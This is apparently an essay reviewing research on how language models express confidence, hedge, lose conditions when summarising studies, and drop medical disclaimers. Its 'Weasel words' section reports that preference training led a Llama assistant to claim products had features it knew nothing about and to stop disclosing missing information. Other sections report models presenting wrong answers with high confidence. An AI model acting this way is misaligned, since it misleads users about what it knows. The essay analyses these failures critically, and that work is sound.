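Terranova and colleagues at the University of Edinburgh surveyed how people read hedges. They recruited ten native speakers of each of seven languages (English, French, German, Italian, Hindi, Japanese and Chinese), and each person gave a probability range for 80 answers. Removing people who failed attention checks left seven to ten annotators per language and about 5,000 judgements. The researchers then fitted a Beta curve to each answer, choosing the parameters that put as much of the curve as possible inside the annotators' ranges.

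Italian and Hindi speakers read more confidence into the weakest hedges than most other speakers did. For about 11% of the answers, the annotators' ranges split into two groups that didn't overlap. In English, this was usually because one person disagreed with everyone else. Real splits were more common in Japanese, often over double hedges such as "I can't assert it, but it may be a". A Beta curve can't have two separate humps in the middle of the range, so it represents these cases poorly.

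The researchers converted new hedges by averaging the curves of the most similar annotated phrases. The results differed from the annotators' average by 7.5 points, compared with 15 and 18 points for two trained models.

They then gave 23 open models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, multiple-choice questions in all seven languages, and compared four signals of confidence:

- the probability that the model assigned to the letter of its chosen option
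- the share of ten repeated answers that agreed
- the hedge that the model wrote when asked for one
- the percentage that it stated when asked for one

The option probabilities were the best calibrated, followed by agreement, then hedges, then stated percentages. Models tended to give percentages in multiples of five. They sometimes expressed confidence below 25%, which is lower than the chance of guessing correctly among four options.

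Asking for a hedge also seemed to make the model's option probabilities less well calibrated. Their calibration error was 0.11 when the model only had to pick a letter, and 0.28 when it also had to add a hedge.

The ranking changed when five of the models answered without seeing any options. Hedges had a calibration error of 0.49, slightly better than the 0.54 for token probabilities, which in free text partly measure how fluent a sentence is. The models got only about a quarter of the answers right, and neither signal separated right answers from wrong ones well, with both AUROCs around 0.56. This result matters more for written advice than the multiple-choice ranking does, because people rarely give an assistant four options to choose from.

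Instruction tuning made option probabilities and agreement better at separating right answers from wrong ones, but it worsened their calibration. It generally improved the calibration of hedges and percentages, probably because the tuned models were better at following the request to express confidence.

Models were significantly better calibrated in English than in every other language tested except French. They also answered more accurately in English, but that explained only part of the difference in calibration. Someone who asks the same question in Italian may therefore get a less reliable answer and a less reliable indication of how much to trust it.

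### Hedges against percentages

Hedges did better in an earlier study of 80 models, *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (Tao, Dong and colleagues, 2025). On difficult multiple-choice questions, hedges beat both stated percentages and token probabilities on calibration and discrimination. The two studies probably disagree about token probabilities because Tao and colleagues averaged them over every token in the response, including the reasoning, while the Edinburgh researchers used only the option letter.

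The two groups also disagree about post-training. Tao and colleagues found that it improved both calibration and discrimination for all three signals, including token probabilities, in the Qwen3 family. For internal signals, the Edinburgh result seems more reliable because it covers five model families rather than one.

Across the 80 models, how well a model's hedges were calibrated was almost unrelated to how well they separated right answers from wrong ones, as measured by AUROC. AUROC was over 10% higher on subjects such as mathematics and physics than on law, history, philosophy and psychology. Some small models got good AUROCs because they did not follow the instructions. The judge scored their malformed answers as uncertain, and many of those answers were wrong.

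The same group's later study, which produced the mapper, used questions without options. Its results for two leading models of 2025 on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, show how much depends on the model:

| Model and request | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, no request | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, asked to hedge | 0.20 | 0.82 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, asked for a percentage | 0.49 | 0.49 |
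| GPT-5, no request | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5, asked to hedge | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5, asked for a percentage | 0.43 | 0.72 |

Claude Sonnet 4's hedges helped distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones, but its percentages did not. GPT-5 showed the opposite pattern. Some of Claude's improvement may come from declining to answer, because Tao and colleagues counted refusals as zero confidence when calculating AUROC and excluded them from the calibration error. On two easier sets of questions, GPT-5 mini's percentages also separated right answers from wrong ones better than its hedges did. I would not conclude from these results that either format is better in general.

 

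### Whether a phrase keeps its accuracy

A reader could avoid the conversion problem by recording how often a model's answers are right when they contain a given phrase. If answers containing "fairly certain" have been right 80% of the time, the reader can take the phrase to mean 80%, whatever it means to other people. Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, call this observed accuracy *marker confidence*. The marker internal confidence in Liu and Cohan's later study applies the same idea to the model's own confidence instead of its accuracy.

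They calculated it for GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and five open models on seven sets of questions, on subjects including common sense, mathematics, medicine and law. When they applied the figures to new questions from the same set, the average calibration error was 8%. On a different set it rose to 18%, slightly worse than the 17% for the percentages the models stated when asked.

The ranking of phrases by how reliable the answers were also changed from one set of questions to another. The rank correlation between sets averaged only 0.21, so a phrase that marked a model's more reliable answers in medicine might mark its less reliable ones in law. Qwen2.5-32B had the highest correlation, at 0.37.

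A phrase's accuracy mostly followed the model's overall accuracy on each set of questions, with an average correlation of 0.76. If a model gets 90% of easy questions right and 50% of hard ones, answers it calls "fairly certain" will tend to be right about 90% of the time on the easy questions and 50% on the hard ones. The phrase then tells the reader little beyond how hard the subject is for the model. In more accurate models, a phrase's accuracy varied less between sets, but with only seven models this is weak evidence that the problem will go away.

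### Rewriting answers to fit the record

A developer can correct a model's wording before anyone sees it, so that readers don't have to learn each model's habits. In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026) first estimate the model's confidence in an answer. The estimate was most successful when based on the agreement among 20 samples. A formula fitted to questions with known answers then adjusts the estimate to match how often the model has been right. The system looks up five hedges that convey roughly the adjusted confidence, and a second model uses them to rewrite the answer.

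This correction, with agreement as the signal, cut the calibration error of five open models' answers by 45% to 59%, depending on the question set. It still cut the error by 30% to 62% when its formula came from a different set, so the correction carries over between sets much better than the accuracy of individual phrases does.

The formula moves all the confidence estimates along a single curve, which normally keeps them in the same order. It can therefore correct the average tone, but the new hedges can't separate right answers from wrong ones any better than the original signal did. The readers in these tests were three small language models, which Yeh and colleagues checked against human ratings. Nobody has shown that the rewritten answers help people decide what to check.

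### The newest models

Results from the second half of 2026 mostly concern confidence stated as a percentage, and they vary a lot by task. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol gave 123 answers with at least 90% confidence on the standard version of a question-answering test. Its confidence in those answers averaged 98.5%, but only 83% of them were right. Claude Fable 5's confidence was much closer to its accuracy. It gave 97 answers with at least 90% confidence, averaging 94.5%, and 95% of them were right.

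Fable 5's confidence was still far from perfect at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. The counts in each confidence band give an AUROC of about 0.72, though this figure is rough because only 13 answers were wrong.

GPT-5.6 Sol looked much better calibrated on another task, telling AI-generated portraits from real ones. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) found that its average confidence was within 0.1 percentage points of its accuracy, while some models tested in June were overconfident by almost 30 points. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) tested 19 models on labelling texts for social scientists. Claude Opus 5, Fable 5.1 and Sonnet 5 had median calibration errors of 0.066 to 0.075, while the other 16, including GPT-5.6 Sol, were all above 0.157. The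 best recent models can be well calibrated, but good calibration on one task is weak evidence of good calibration on another.

Discrimination shows less sign of progress. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least an even chance of settling, then try to settle 87 of them. Its forecasts had an AUROC of 0.714. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) reports worse results when models guessed a writer's age. For five of six frontier models, stated confidence either was unrelated to whether the guess was right or tended to be higher when the guess was wrong.

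### When there is no right answer to give

Sometimes the correct response is to decline to answer. In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues tested five models on this in August 2026, using 500 multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams. The newest model was GPT-5.

Tahermazandarani and colleagues first added warnings that the clinical details might be incomplete. The models' confidence hardly changed. Under the strongest warning, GPT-5's fell from 81% to 80% and GPT-4o's from 91% to 90%. There was little reason for confidence to fall, because the warnings were false and the models answered the questions, which still contained all their original details, about as accurately as before. The researchers nevertheless treat the result as a failure.

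The second test, which replaced the correct option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer", gave more worrying results. GPT-4o chose this option 38% of the time and GPT-5 only 19%. GPT-5's average confidence did at least drop, to 69%. It gave a wrong answer with at least 80% confidence on 19% of the questions, compared with 43% for GPT-4o and 83% for a small Llama model.

However, removing an option doesn't remove any facts about the patient. A model that could identify the right drug might reasonably reject "insufficient information" as false when that drug was missing from the list. Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, avoided this problem by running two tests. One removed the correct option and added "None of the other answers is correct", and the other removed the patient's case and added an option about missing information. Claude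 Opus 4.8 chose the added option about four times in five in each test. The prompt included a statement that such an option might be right, which made the task easier.

Afrasyab also deleted the second half of the user's last message in 50 health conversations, to see whether four models would notice the gap without options to choose from. On a sample of 50 responses, language-model judges gave credit for appropriate uncertainty in 66% to 84% of cases, while two independent clinicians gave it in 52% and 70%. Some of the shortened messages were still answerable, so these figures are rough, but they suggest that automated judges make models look safer than they are.

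### The cost of staying silent

A developer who wants fewer errors can have the model decline to answer whenever its confidence is low. How many correct answers are lost this way depends on discrimination, which is how well the model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* simulates a well-calibrated model that gets 25% of its answers wrong and has an AUROC of 0.71. Cutting that model's error rate to 5% means discarding 52% of its correct answers.

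Suppose people ask this model 1,000 questions, and it would get 750 right and 250 wrong if it answered them all. The published figures make sense if the 5% is a share of all the questions, which allows the model 50 wrong answers. To stay within that limit, it withholds 200 wrong answers and 390 right ones. About one in eight of the 410 answers it still gives is wrong. A user who wanted 95% of the answers they received to be right would lose many more of the correct ones.

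At an AUROC of 0.85, the share of correct answers lost falls to about 28%, and it drops below 5% only at 0.95 or higher. Yona, Geva and Matias find that published methods mostly score between 0.70 and 0.85 on realistic factual questions. Most leading models avoid this loss by answering nearly every question, even though this produces more errors.

They propose instead giving the doubtful answers with hedges. In the example, the user would then receive the 390 right answers that the model would otherwise have withheld, mixed with 200 wrong ones that look the same. That is often better than withholding them all, especially if the answers are easy to check. But hedging doesn't make the model better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, so the user still has to sort them.

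Some researchers think better tools could remove much of this drawback. They believe models' activations already represent whether a statement is true, but current probes are too crude to read it. Yona, Geva and Matias are sceptical because probes trained on one kind of statement often fail on another, and models produce some false answers with high internal confidence. Training a model to confess its mistakes has also worked for deliberate rule-breaking but not for factual errors.

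This is good evidence against current probes, but it can't rule out better ones. The range of 0.70 to 0.85 describes existing methods and is not a proven limit. Better probes would help most where a model has learned the right answer but fails to use it, and much less where it never learned the answer. If a model has read "six years" thousands of times but never the rule for deeds, its activations may contain nothing that marks "six years" as wrong.

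## Conditions and limits left out of summaries and advice

An answer can score well on both faithfulness and calibration and still mislead readers whose circumstances differ from the usual case. "You have six years to bring this claim" is bad advice for someone whose contract is a deed, and for someone in Scotland, where the Prescription and Limitation (Scotland) Act 1973 generally allows five years. These readers can't tell from the sentence that it doesn't apply to them.

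This failure is easiest to study in summaries because a researcher can compare the summary with the original and see which conditions were left out.

### Three ways to broaden a finding

Take a trial of dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, in young people with type 2 diabetes. It concluded that a weekly dose of 0.75 or 1.5 mg controlled blood sugar better than a placebo through 26 weeks, whether or not the patients also took metformin or basal insulin, and that it had no effect on body mass index (BMI). A writer could broaden this conclusion in three ways:

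- From the studied group to people in general: "Dulaglutide improved blood-sugar control in people with type 2 diabetes." This now covers adults, whom the trial did not study.
- From past tense to present tense: "Dulaglutide improves blood-sugar control in young people with type 2 diabetes." The original described what happened in one trial, and this sentence states a general fact about the drug.
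- From a finding to a recommendation: "Doctors should offer dulaglutide to young people with type 2 diabetes." Whether they should also depends on side effects, cost and the other drugs available.

*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) quotes a summary of this trial by Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. The summary called dulaglutide "an effective and safe treatment option" for blood-sugar control in young people with the disease. It kept the age group but switched to the present tense and left out the dose, the 26-week period, the placebo and the BMI result. It also added "safe", although the trial's stated conclusion made no claim about safety.

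### Ten models and 4,900 summaries

Peters and Chin-Yee had models summarise 200 abstracts, half from leading medical journals such as the *Lancet* and half from multidisciplinary journals such as *Nature* and *Science*. Some models also summarised 100 full clinical articles. Four of the ten models were in wide use in January 2024, and the other six were newer ones tested in March 2025.

Two coders then looked for three features in each text's results. The first was a *generic*, a present-tense statement about a whole category with no quantifier such as "many" or "75%" (as in "parental warmth is protective"). The second was any result in the present tense, and the third was a recommendation. The coders classed a text's conclusion as "generalised" if the text had at least one of these features. A third coder, who didn't know where each text came from, checked 100 of the texts, and agreement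 was good (kappa between 0.79 and 0.95, where 1 is perfect).

Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 had a generalised conclusion. The models' summaries of the same abstracts had many more:

| Model | Plain request | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 19% | not tested |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 46% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| Llama 2 70B | 51% | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
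| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | not tested |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | not tested |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

Six of the ten models differed significantly from the original abstracts. GPT-3.5 Turbo and the three Claude models did not, and Peters and Chin-Yee suggest using Claude to summarise science. But the evidence for the newest Claude model is weak. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's percentage was almost the same as that of ChatGPT-4.5, which counts as overgeneralising (40% and 41%), and its p-value was just above the 0.05 threshold (0.064, compared with 0.047 for ChatGPT-4.5). Claude's percentage also doubled between version 2 and version 3.7.

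Peters and Chin-Yee conclude that newer models tended to do worse. This is clearly true of Llama, but OpenAI's models followed no steady trend. ChatGPT-4o did worse than GPT-4 Turbo, and ChatGPT-4.5 did better. The test included no older version of DeepSeek for comparison.

Telling models not to introduce any inaccuracies almost doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion (odds ratio 1.90), with by far the largest increase in DeepSeek. Peters and Chin-Yee compare this to telling someone not to think of a pink elephant, but they acknowledge that the idea is untested. The instruction's failure to help is less surprising than the harm it did, since few people would call changing "improved" to "improves" an inaccuracy. Telling models to take a deep breath and work step by step made no significant difference.

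### Against human summaries

For the 100 clinical articles, Peters and Chin-Yee also had summaries from *NEJM Journal Watch*, in which experts summarise new research for other experts. These were about as restrained as the articles themselves. Summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek were less restrained, with an odds ratio of 4.85 between the models and the human writers (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70).

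The paper describes this as "nearly five times more likely", a rather broad reading of an odds ratio. If 30% of the human summaries had contained a generalised conclusion, an odds ratio of 4.85 would mean that about 68% of the models' summaries did, a little over twice the human share. Individual models also differed widely from this average. The published coefficients give odds ratios of about 2 for GPT-4 Turbo used through its API, 17 for ChatGPT-4o and 29 for DeepSeek.

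This comparison did not include Claude, and its human writers were unusually careful. Peters and Chin-Yee point out that university press offices have more reason than these writers to exaggerate a result.

### What these figures count

The coding mostly tests for changes in tense. Peters and Chin-Yee break the changes down by type for the four older models. In every row of that breakdown, the number of summaries that introduced a generalised conclusion where the abstract had none equals the number that moved from past to present tense.

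Some of those changes are harmless. One abstract reported that bariatric surgery "was associated" with less obesity-related cancer, and DeepSeek wrote that it "is associated" with less. DeepSeek kept both the patient group and the comparison with people who had no surgery, yet this counts as an overgeneralisation, like the dulaglutide summary. But "Dulaglutide improved blood-sugar control" would count as restricted, although it omits every condition in the original. The percentages are therefore good evidence that models rewrite findings as general facts, but only a rough guide to how often they omit a condition that matters.

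Recommendations changed much less often. With a plain request, the older models added a recommendation to 1.5–3% of their summaries and removed one from 2–5%, so they gave slightly less advice than the abstracts did. The additions could still be serious. One abstract concluded that surgeons could safely and successfully perform a certain vein operation on patients who had no other surgical option. DeepSeek called it a "safe and effective treatment option", although the abstract's conclusion didn't establish that the operation works as a treatment.

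### Tests of newer models

No one seems to have published a direct repeat of this experiment on the leading models of late 2026. Two studies from June 2026 come close, but both measure lost uncertainty rather than lost scope.

*From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) had models rewrite scientific and medical texts and checked whether the rewrites expressed the same degree of certainty. The certainty shifted in up to 75% of outputs, and most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise it as to lower it. When a model rewrote its own output repeatedly, most of the shift in scientific texts came in the first round, but in medical texts it kept growing, so the shift could build up in a clinical note that passes through several automated steps.

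*Possible or Definite?* (2026) tested whether three smaller or cheaper models preserve doubt about a diagnosis. In summaries, Claude Haiku 4.5 turned about 42% of the uncertain diagnoses it kept into definite ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, did so for about 38%. A prompt meant to prevent this reduced the figures to 25%, 24% and 29%. The models added needless hedges in about 2% of cases.

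So prompts can help, although Peters and Chin-Yee found that theirs backfired. The results most likely differ because these prompts targeted the specific problem, whereas Peters and Chin-Yee asked only for accuracy, but the models and measures also differ.

The evidence on randomness also conflicts. Peters and Chin-Yee found that a temperature of 0, at which the software always picks the most probable token, cut the odds of a generalised conclusion by 76% compared with a common higher setting, and they recommend it for important work. *From 'May' to 'Is'* found that always picking the most probable token made shifts in certainty more common, mainly by making texts sound surer. A temperature of 0 may therefore reduce generalised conclusions but cause more shifts in certainty.

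### How people and models read a generic

*Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026) tested whether tense and hedging affect how readers judge research conclusions. The researchers showed 18 conclusions to 192 lay people and 240 people with postgraduate degrees, mostly in psychology and biomedicine. Each conclusion took one of three forms: a generic ("statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events"), a past-tense version, or a version with "might" or "the study suggests". Participants used five-point scales to rate how widely the conclusion applied, how credible it was, and how likely they were to use it or read more. The researchers also collected 50 responses each from ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1.

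Across all groups, readers rated the past-tense versions 0.36 points lower than generics for how widely they applied, and the hedged versions 0.30 points lower. This effect was modest, and it was smaller for lay people than for psychologists, so rewriting a summary in the past tense may do little for the readers who most need to know the limits. Readers did, however, find the past-tense versions slightly more credible than generics.

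ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek rated generics as applying more widely than lay people or biomedical researchers did. ChatGPT-5's ratings were 0.25 points higher than lay people's and DeepSeek's were 0.53 higher, while the researchers' were 0.48 lower. ChatGPT-5 also rated the credibility of generics more than one point higher than lay people did.

Peters and colleagues then asked people and ChatGPT-5 which wording would best report a significant, medium-sized effect. Of the people who made a choice, 64% picked "this study suggests" and 6% picked the unhedged generic statement. ChatGPT-5 picked the generic statement 52% of the time, and one of its responses included the claim that hedging can "dilute the message".

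One suggested explanation is that models fill summaries with generics because they rate generics too highly. DeepSeek doesn't fit this explanation well, because it gave generics the broadest reading of any group but chose one in only 2 of 50 responses. A model's ratings of single sentences out of context may not predict very well how it writes a summary.

### Abstracts that already overstate

A summary can match an abstract and still overstate the study if the abstract already does. Of the 100 abstracts that Peters and Chin-Yee took from *Nature*, *Science* and similar journals, 88 had a generalised conclusion, compared with 91 of GPT-4 Turbo's summaries. The model therefore broadened conclusions almost entirely in medicine, where the journals prefer the past tense.

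Models often have access to an article's abstract but not its full text, which may be behind a paywall. Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, gave GPT-OSS-120B full articles from eight journals and asked it to rate, from 1 to 10, how strongly each abstract, discussion and conclusion stated the main result. About 14,000 articles had all three ratings. In six of the eight journals, including those on healthcare, chemistry and electronics, the discussion made the weakest claim. In the humanities and social science journals, all three sections made about equally strong claims.

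The risk is plausible, because researchers usually explain what their result doesn't show in the discussion, but Thelwall did not test it directly. Thelwall gave the model the whole article every time, so the study doesn't show what a model would write if it had only the abstract. The study also relied on one model's ratings, without human ratings for comparison. Thelwall argues that the model's reading is what matters here, because a model will be passing the finding on. That is reasonable for a model's first impression of a paper, but how a model rates a claim may not match how it words that claim, as happened with DeepSeek.

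Summaries would be better judged against the study's evidence than against its abstract. *RIGOURATE* (2026) uses this standard to score each claim in a paper from 0 to 1 for how far its strength and scope exceed what the paper's methods and results support. A tool like this could distinguish a model that inflated a finding from one that copied an inflated abstract.

### Rules that hold in only one part of the UK

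In advice there may be no source text to compare, so checking for a missing condition requires someone who knows the rules. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, had its own staff do this. For Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in October 2026, they asked several leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Staff scored the answers by hand on five criteria:

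- factuality, including whether an answer represents the evidence correctly
- transparency, which covers sources, limitations and uncertainty
- timeliness
- consistency from day to day and between different wordings
- civic responsibility, such as balance on democratic questions

The chatbots answered many of the questions accurately and reliably, and none repeated the central falsehood behind the more sensitive civic topics.

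Many rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, but several models answered questions about such rules as if one answer applied in all four. A fact-checker who looked only for false statements might accept these answers, because each one describes a real rule. Full Fact also found chatbots presenting outdated policies and figures as current, which is much the same error because the answers leave out when the information applied.

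The benchmark has only 22 questions, so it can't show how common the problem is across public services, but it does show that the problem persisted in leading products in the second half of 2026. The Reuters Institute's *How AI chatbots responded to questions about the 2024 UK election* includes an older case. One answer correctly listed the nationalities that can vote but left out the requirement to live in the UK. An Irish citizen living in Dublin could easily have concluded from it that they could vote.

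In a test of five chatbots with 250 health questions, reported by BMJ Future Health in May 2026, the chatbots also answered confidently with few caveats. Of their responses, 30% were somewhat problematic and 20% highly problematic. They did best on vaccines and cancer and worst on stem cells, athletic performance and nutrition. Open-ended questions produced a disproportionate share of the worst answers, possibly in part because they leave the model to decide which conditions to mention.

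### Which conditions a writer can drop

A summary has to leave out some conditions to be shorter than the original, and some broad claims are correct. Peters and Chin-Yee accept both points, and add that readers reasonably want to know what a result means for them now. They still judge summaries against the original text, because someone who asks for a summary wants to know what the text says.

A summary's general claims are harder to judge when the model can draw on evidence outside the text. Many trials support the claim that statins reduce cardiovascular events, so a model summarising one of those trials could correctly state it as a general fact. Peters and colleagues found that DeepSeek often supported its high ratings by citing related findings or a consensus. They accept that such ratings can be justified, but warn that the published literature underreports null results and that a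 reliable average can hide large differences between people.

Background knowledge justifies some broad claims, but the writer should then say where the support comes from. For example, a writer can accurately say, "This trial agrees with many earlier ones that statins reduce cardiovascular events." Writing "This trial shows that statins reduce cardiovascular events" attributes the evidence from many trials to one, and if the same sentence were about a new drug, that one trial would be its only support.

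A reasonable test for each remaining condition is to imagine someone for whom it fails. The condition stays if that person is likely to read the text, the claim would be false or much weaker for them, and knowing this would change what they do.

If the dulaglutide summary is for parents of children with diabetes, it can omit the phrase about metformin and insulin, because the result held with or without them. It can also omit the exact doses, since a doctor will set the dose, though a summary for doctors would need them. It should keep the 26 weeks because diabetes lasts for decades, the placebo because a parent may be comparing two drugs, and the BMI result because it matters to any family hoping for weight loss. The summary could then read, "In a 26-week trial, weekly dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than placebo in young people with type 2 diabetes, but did not change their BMI."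 This takes 25 words, compared with 43 for the original conclusion and 18 for Llama's version. The three conditions are worth the seven extra words because they could change a decision.

Checklists can help keep conditions in summaries. *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) has judges check, among other things, whether a summary presents a claim as definitive when the source made it conditional. This catches lost conditions, but it doesn't distinguish important conditions from unimportant ones, and it can't catch a condition that the source left out.

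The test also requires some idea of who is reading. A journalist has a rough picture of the audience, but a chatbot asked about a time limit may not know whether the user is in Leeds or Glasgow. It can ask, or put the condition first ("In England and Wales, you generally have six years") so that a user in Glasgow knows to look further.

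## Hedges and disclaimers that tell the reader nothing

A condition is worth keeping in a summary if it could change what a reader does. Similarly, a hedge is informative if removing it would change what the reader should believe or check. Other hedges make an answer longer and the informative ones harder to notice.

Suppose an assistant reads a client's papers and works out a deadline. The delivery note that dates the breach is blurred, but everything else is clear. The assistant could express its doubt in three ways:

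- With "may" throughout: "The supplier may have broken the contract in June 2021. You may have six years to sue, so your deadline may be June 2027."
- With a closing disclaimer: "The supplier broke the contract in June 2021. You have six years to sue, so your deadline is June 2027. This is not legal advice and may contain errors."
- With a hedge on the date: "The supplier seems to have broken the contract in June 2021, but the date on the delivery note is blurred. You have six years to sue, so if that date is right, your deadline is June 2027."

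Only from the last version would the client know to find a clearer copy of the note. When every sentence has a "may", the client can't tell the doubtful date from the settled rule. The disclaimer would have appeared even if the note had been fully legible, so the client learns nothing about the date from it.

Hedges help a reader decide what to check only if they appear more often on wrong claims than on right ones.

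A disclaimer can still help a newcomer who assumed that a solicitor had checked the answer. But they only need to learn once that no solicitor checks the answers, and a permanent notice on the screen would be enough.

### The decline of medical disclaimers

Medical disclaimers are the best-documented case of a general warning becoming rarer. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) put 500 medical questions, three times each, to models released between 2022 and 2025. It counted only explicit statements that the model is not a medical professional, such as "I am not qualified to give medical advice". These appeared in 26.3% of answers from 2022 models, 12.4% from 2023, 7.5% from 2024 and 0.97% from 2025. GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 never included one.

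The starting figure is weak evidence because it comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. The later drop, from 12.4% to 0.97%, is more convincing because it is based on several models per year.

Sharma and colleagues also tested models on 1,500 mammograms, chest X-rays and skin images, and report that the share of outputs with disclaimers fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The 2025 figure doesn't fit their results for individual models. Gemini 2.0 Flash included disclaimers for 26% of skin images, 27% of mammograms and 69% of chest X-rays, so a simple average of the four 2025 models would be about 10%.

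Users may not have lost much information. GPT-3.5 Turbo put a disclaimer in 80.7% of its answers about mental health but in only 0.3% of those about drug safety and interactions, where a wrong answer can do immediate harm. With images, models included disclaimers significantly more often for high-risk cases, such as suspicious mammograms, than for low-risk ones. But an answer about a more serious disease is not necessarily more likely to be wrong.

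Disclaimers can help readers spot dangerous answers only if they appear more often on those answers than on safe ones. In *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies*, which used ten fictional eye emergencies, the share of DeepSeek R1's answers with a disclaimer had almost no linear correlation with the share that were potentially harmful. Ten cases are too few to settle the matter, but the result suggests that a patient could not have used the disclaimers to identify the bad answers.

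Other studies found far more disclaimers, partly because they defined them more broadly. Sharma and colleagues did not count advice to see a doctor, but *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* did, and found a disclaimer or referral in 99% of responses. It also found that models gave more explicit and urgent referrals in urgent cases. Users could therefore learn almost nothing from the mere presence of a referral, though they might learn a lot from how urgent it was.

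How often models give disclaimers also depends on the kind of task. In *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*, ChatGPT 5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet gave disclaimers on all 25 text questions about low back pain and on none of the five questions with images. *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models in Cerebral Palsy* reports disclaimers in 96.9% of GPT-4o's responses about hip X-rays, although Sharma and colleagues found almost none in the late-2024 versions of the same model. The wording of the request can also change the rate. In *Assessing large language models as assistive tools in medical consultations*, which covers Kawasaki disease, GPT-4o included a cautionary statement in about 70% of its responses with one style of prompt and in 1.3% with another.

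Assistants probably say "I am not a doctor" less often now when answering plain questions, but there is little sign that they have stopped telling people to see one. Sharma and colleagues want a disclaimer in every medical answer, adapted to how serious the case is. They worry that users will mistake fluent text for advice a clinician has approved. The worry is reasonable, but only the part of the disclaimer adapted to the case would help a user decide what to do about a particular answer.

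### Weasel words

Some hedges sound informative but give the reader nothing to check. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "weasel words" for vague expressions that avoid a firm statement, such as "many experts say" and "it could be argued". One of its examples, written by GPT-4o mini, is "Studies suggest our product may help improve results in some cases." The sentence contains three qualifications, but a customer can't tell which studies are meant, how likely the improvement is, or in which cases to expect it.

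Liang and colleagues used another model, o3-mini, to look for weasel words in answers to political questions. It found them in 36% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers and 83% of GPT-4o mini's. For bad-faith questions about conspiracy theories, the figure for GPT-4o mini was 91%.

These percentages are rough because human raters barely agreed on what counts as a weasel word or any of the other faults in the study (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.03 to 0.18, where 1 is perfect agreement). However, o3-mini matched the majority of raters 70% to 90% of the time. Some of the vagueness may be deliberate, since developers often want their models to stay neutral on politics. A neutral answer can still be specific, for example by naming the main arguments and who makes them.

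The same study shows that a model can become vaguer and more overconfident at the same time. In a simulated shop, an assistant helped users choose between products whose features only it could see, and its information was sometimes incomplete. Liang and colleagues compared small Llama models before and after preference training that rewarded user satisfaction. After the training, weasel words rose by 26.8% and unverified claims by 55.6%.

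When Llama 3 8B, acting as the assistant, had no information about the feature a user wanted, it disclosed this 62% of the time before the training and 10% afterwards. The share of these cases in which it claimed that the product had the feature rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. The training therefore increased vague language while removing most of the statements of doubt that a buyer could use.

After training, the unverified claims were associated with significantly worse purchases, while weasel words had no significant effect. Before training, weasel words had been associated with slightly worse purchases. This suggests that vague language is a smaller problem than false certainty, though results from a simulated shop may not apply to medical or legal advice.

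### Asking for a straight answer

Models will also drop most of their hedges if the user asks them to. *Demands Are All You Need* (2026), a high-school freshman's first paper, tested this with 50 factual questions and 50 questions of opinion. The student put each question to GPT-4o mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in three ways, which gave 900 responses. One version invited "caveats or nuances", one was the plain question, and one demanded "a straight answer" with "No maybes, no qualifiers". GPT-4o mini scored the hedging in each response from 0 (none) to 4 (excessive):

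| Question type | Caveats invited | Plain question | Straight answer demanded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact | 0.81 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Opinion | 2.38 | 1.59 | 0.43 |

The student attributes the drop mainly to how forcefully the user asks. But a user who says "no qualifiers" is also telling the model not to hedge, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the tone from the effect of the instruction. The student also ran each combination only once. A human rater matched GPT-4o mini's score exactly for 67 of 100 sampled responses and came within one point for 92. These problems make the exact scores uncertain, but they could hardly explain a drop from 2.38 to 0.43.

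The model has the same information however the user asks. If its hedges depend this much on the request, a reader who doesn't know what the user asked for can't treat a missing hedge as a sign of confidence. This matters most when someone demands a straight answer and forwards only the answer to a colleague.

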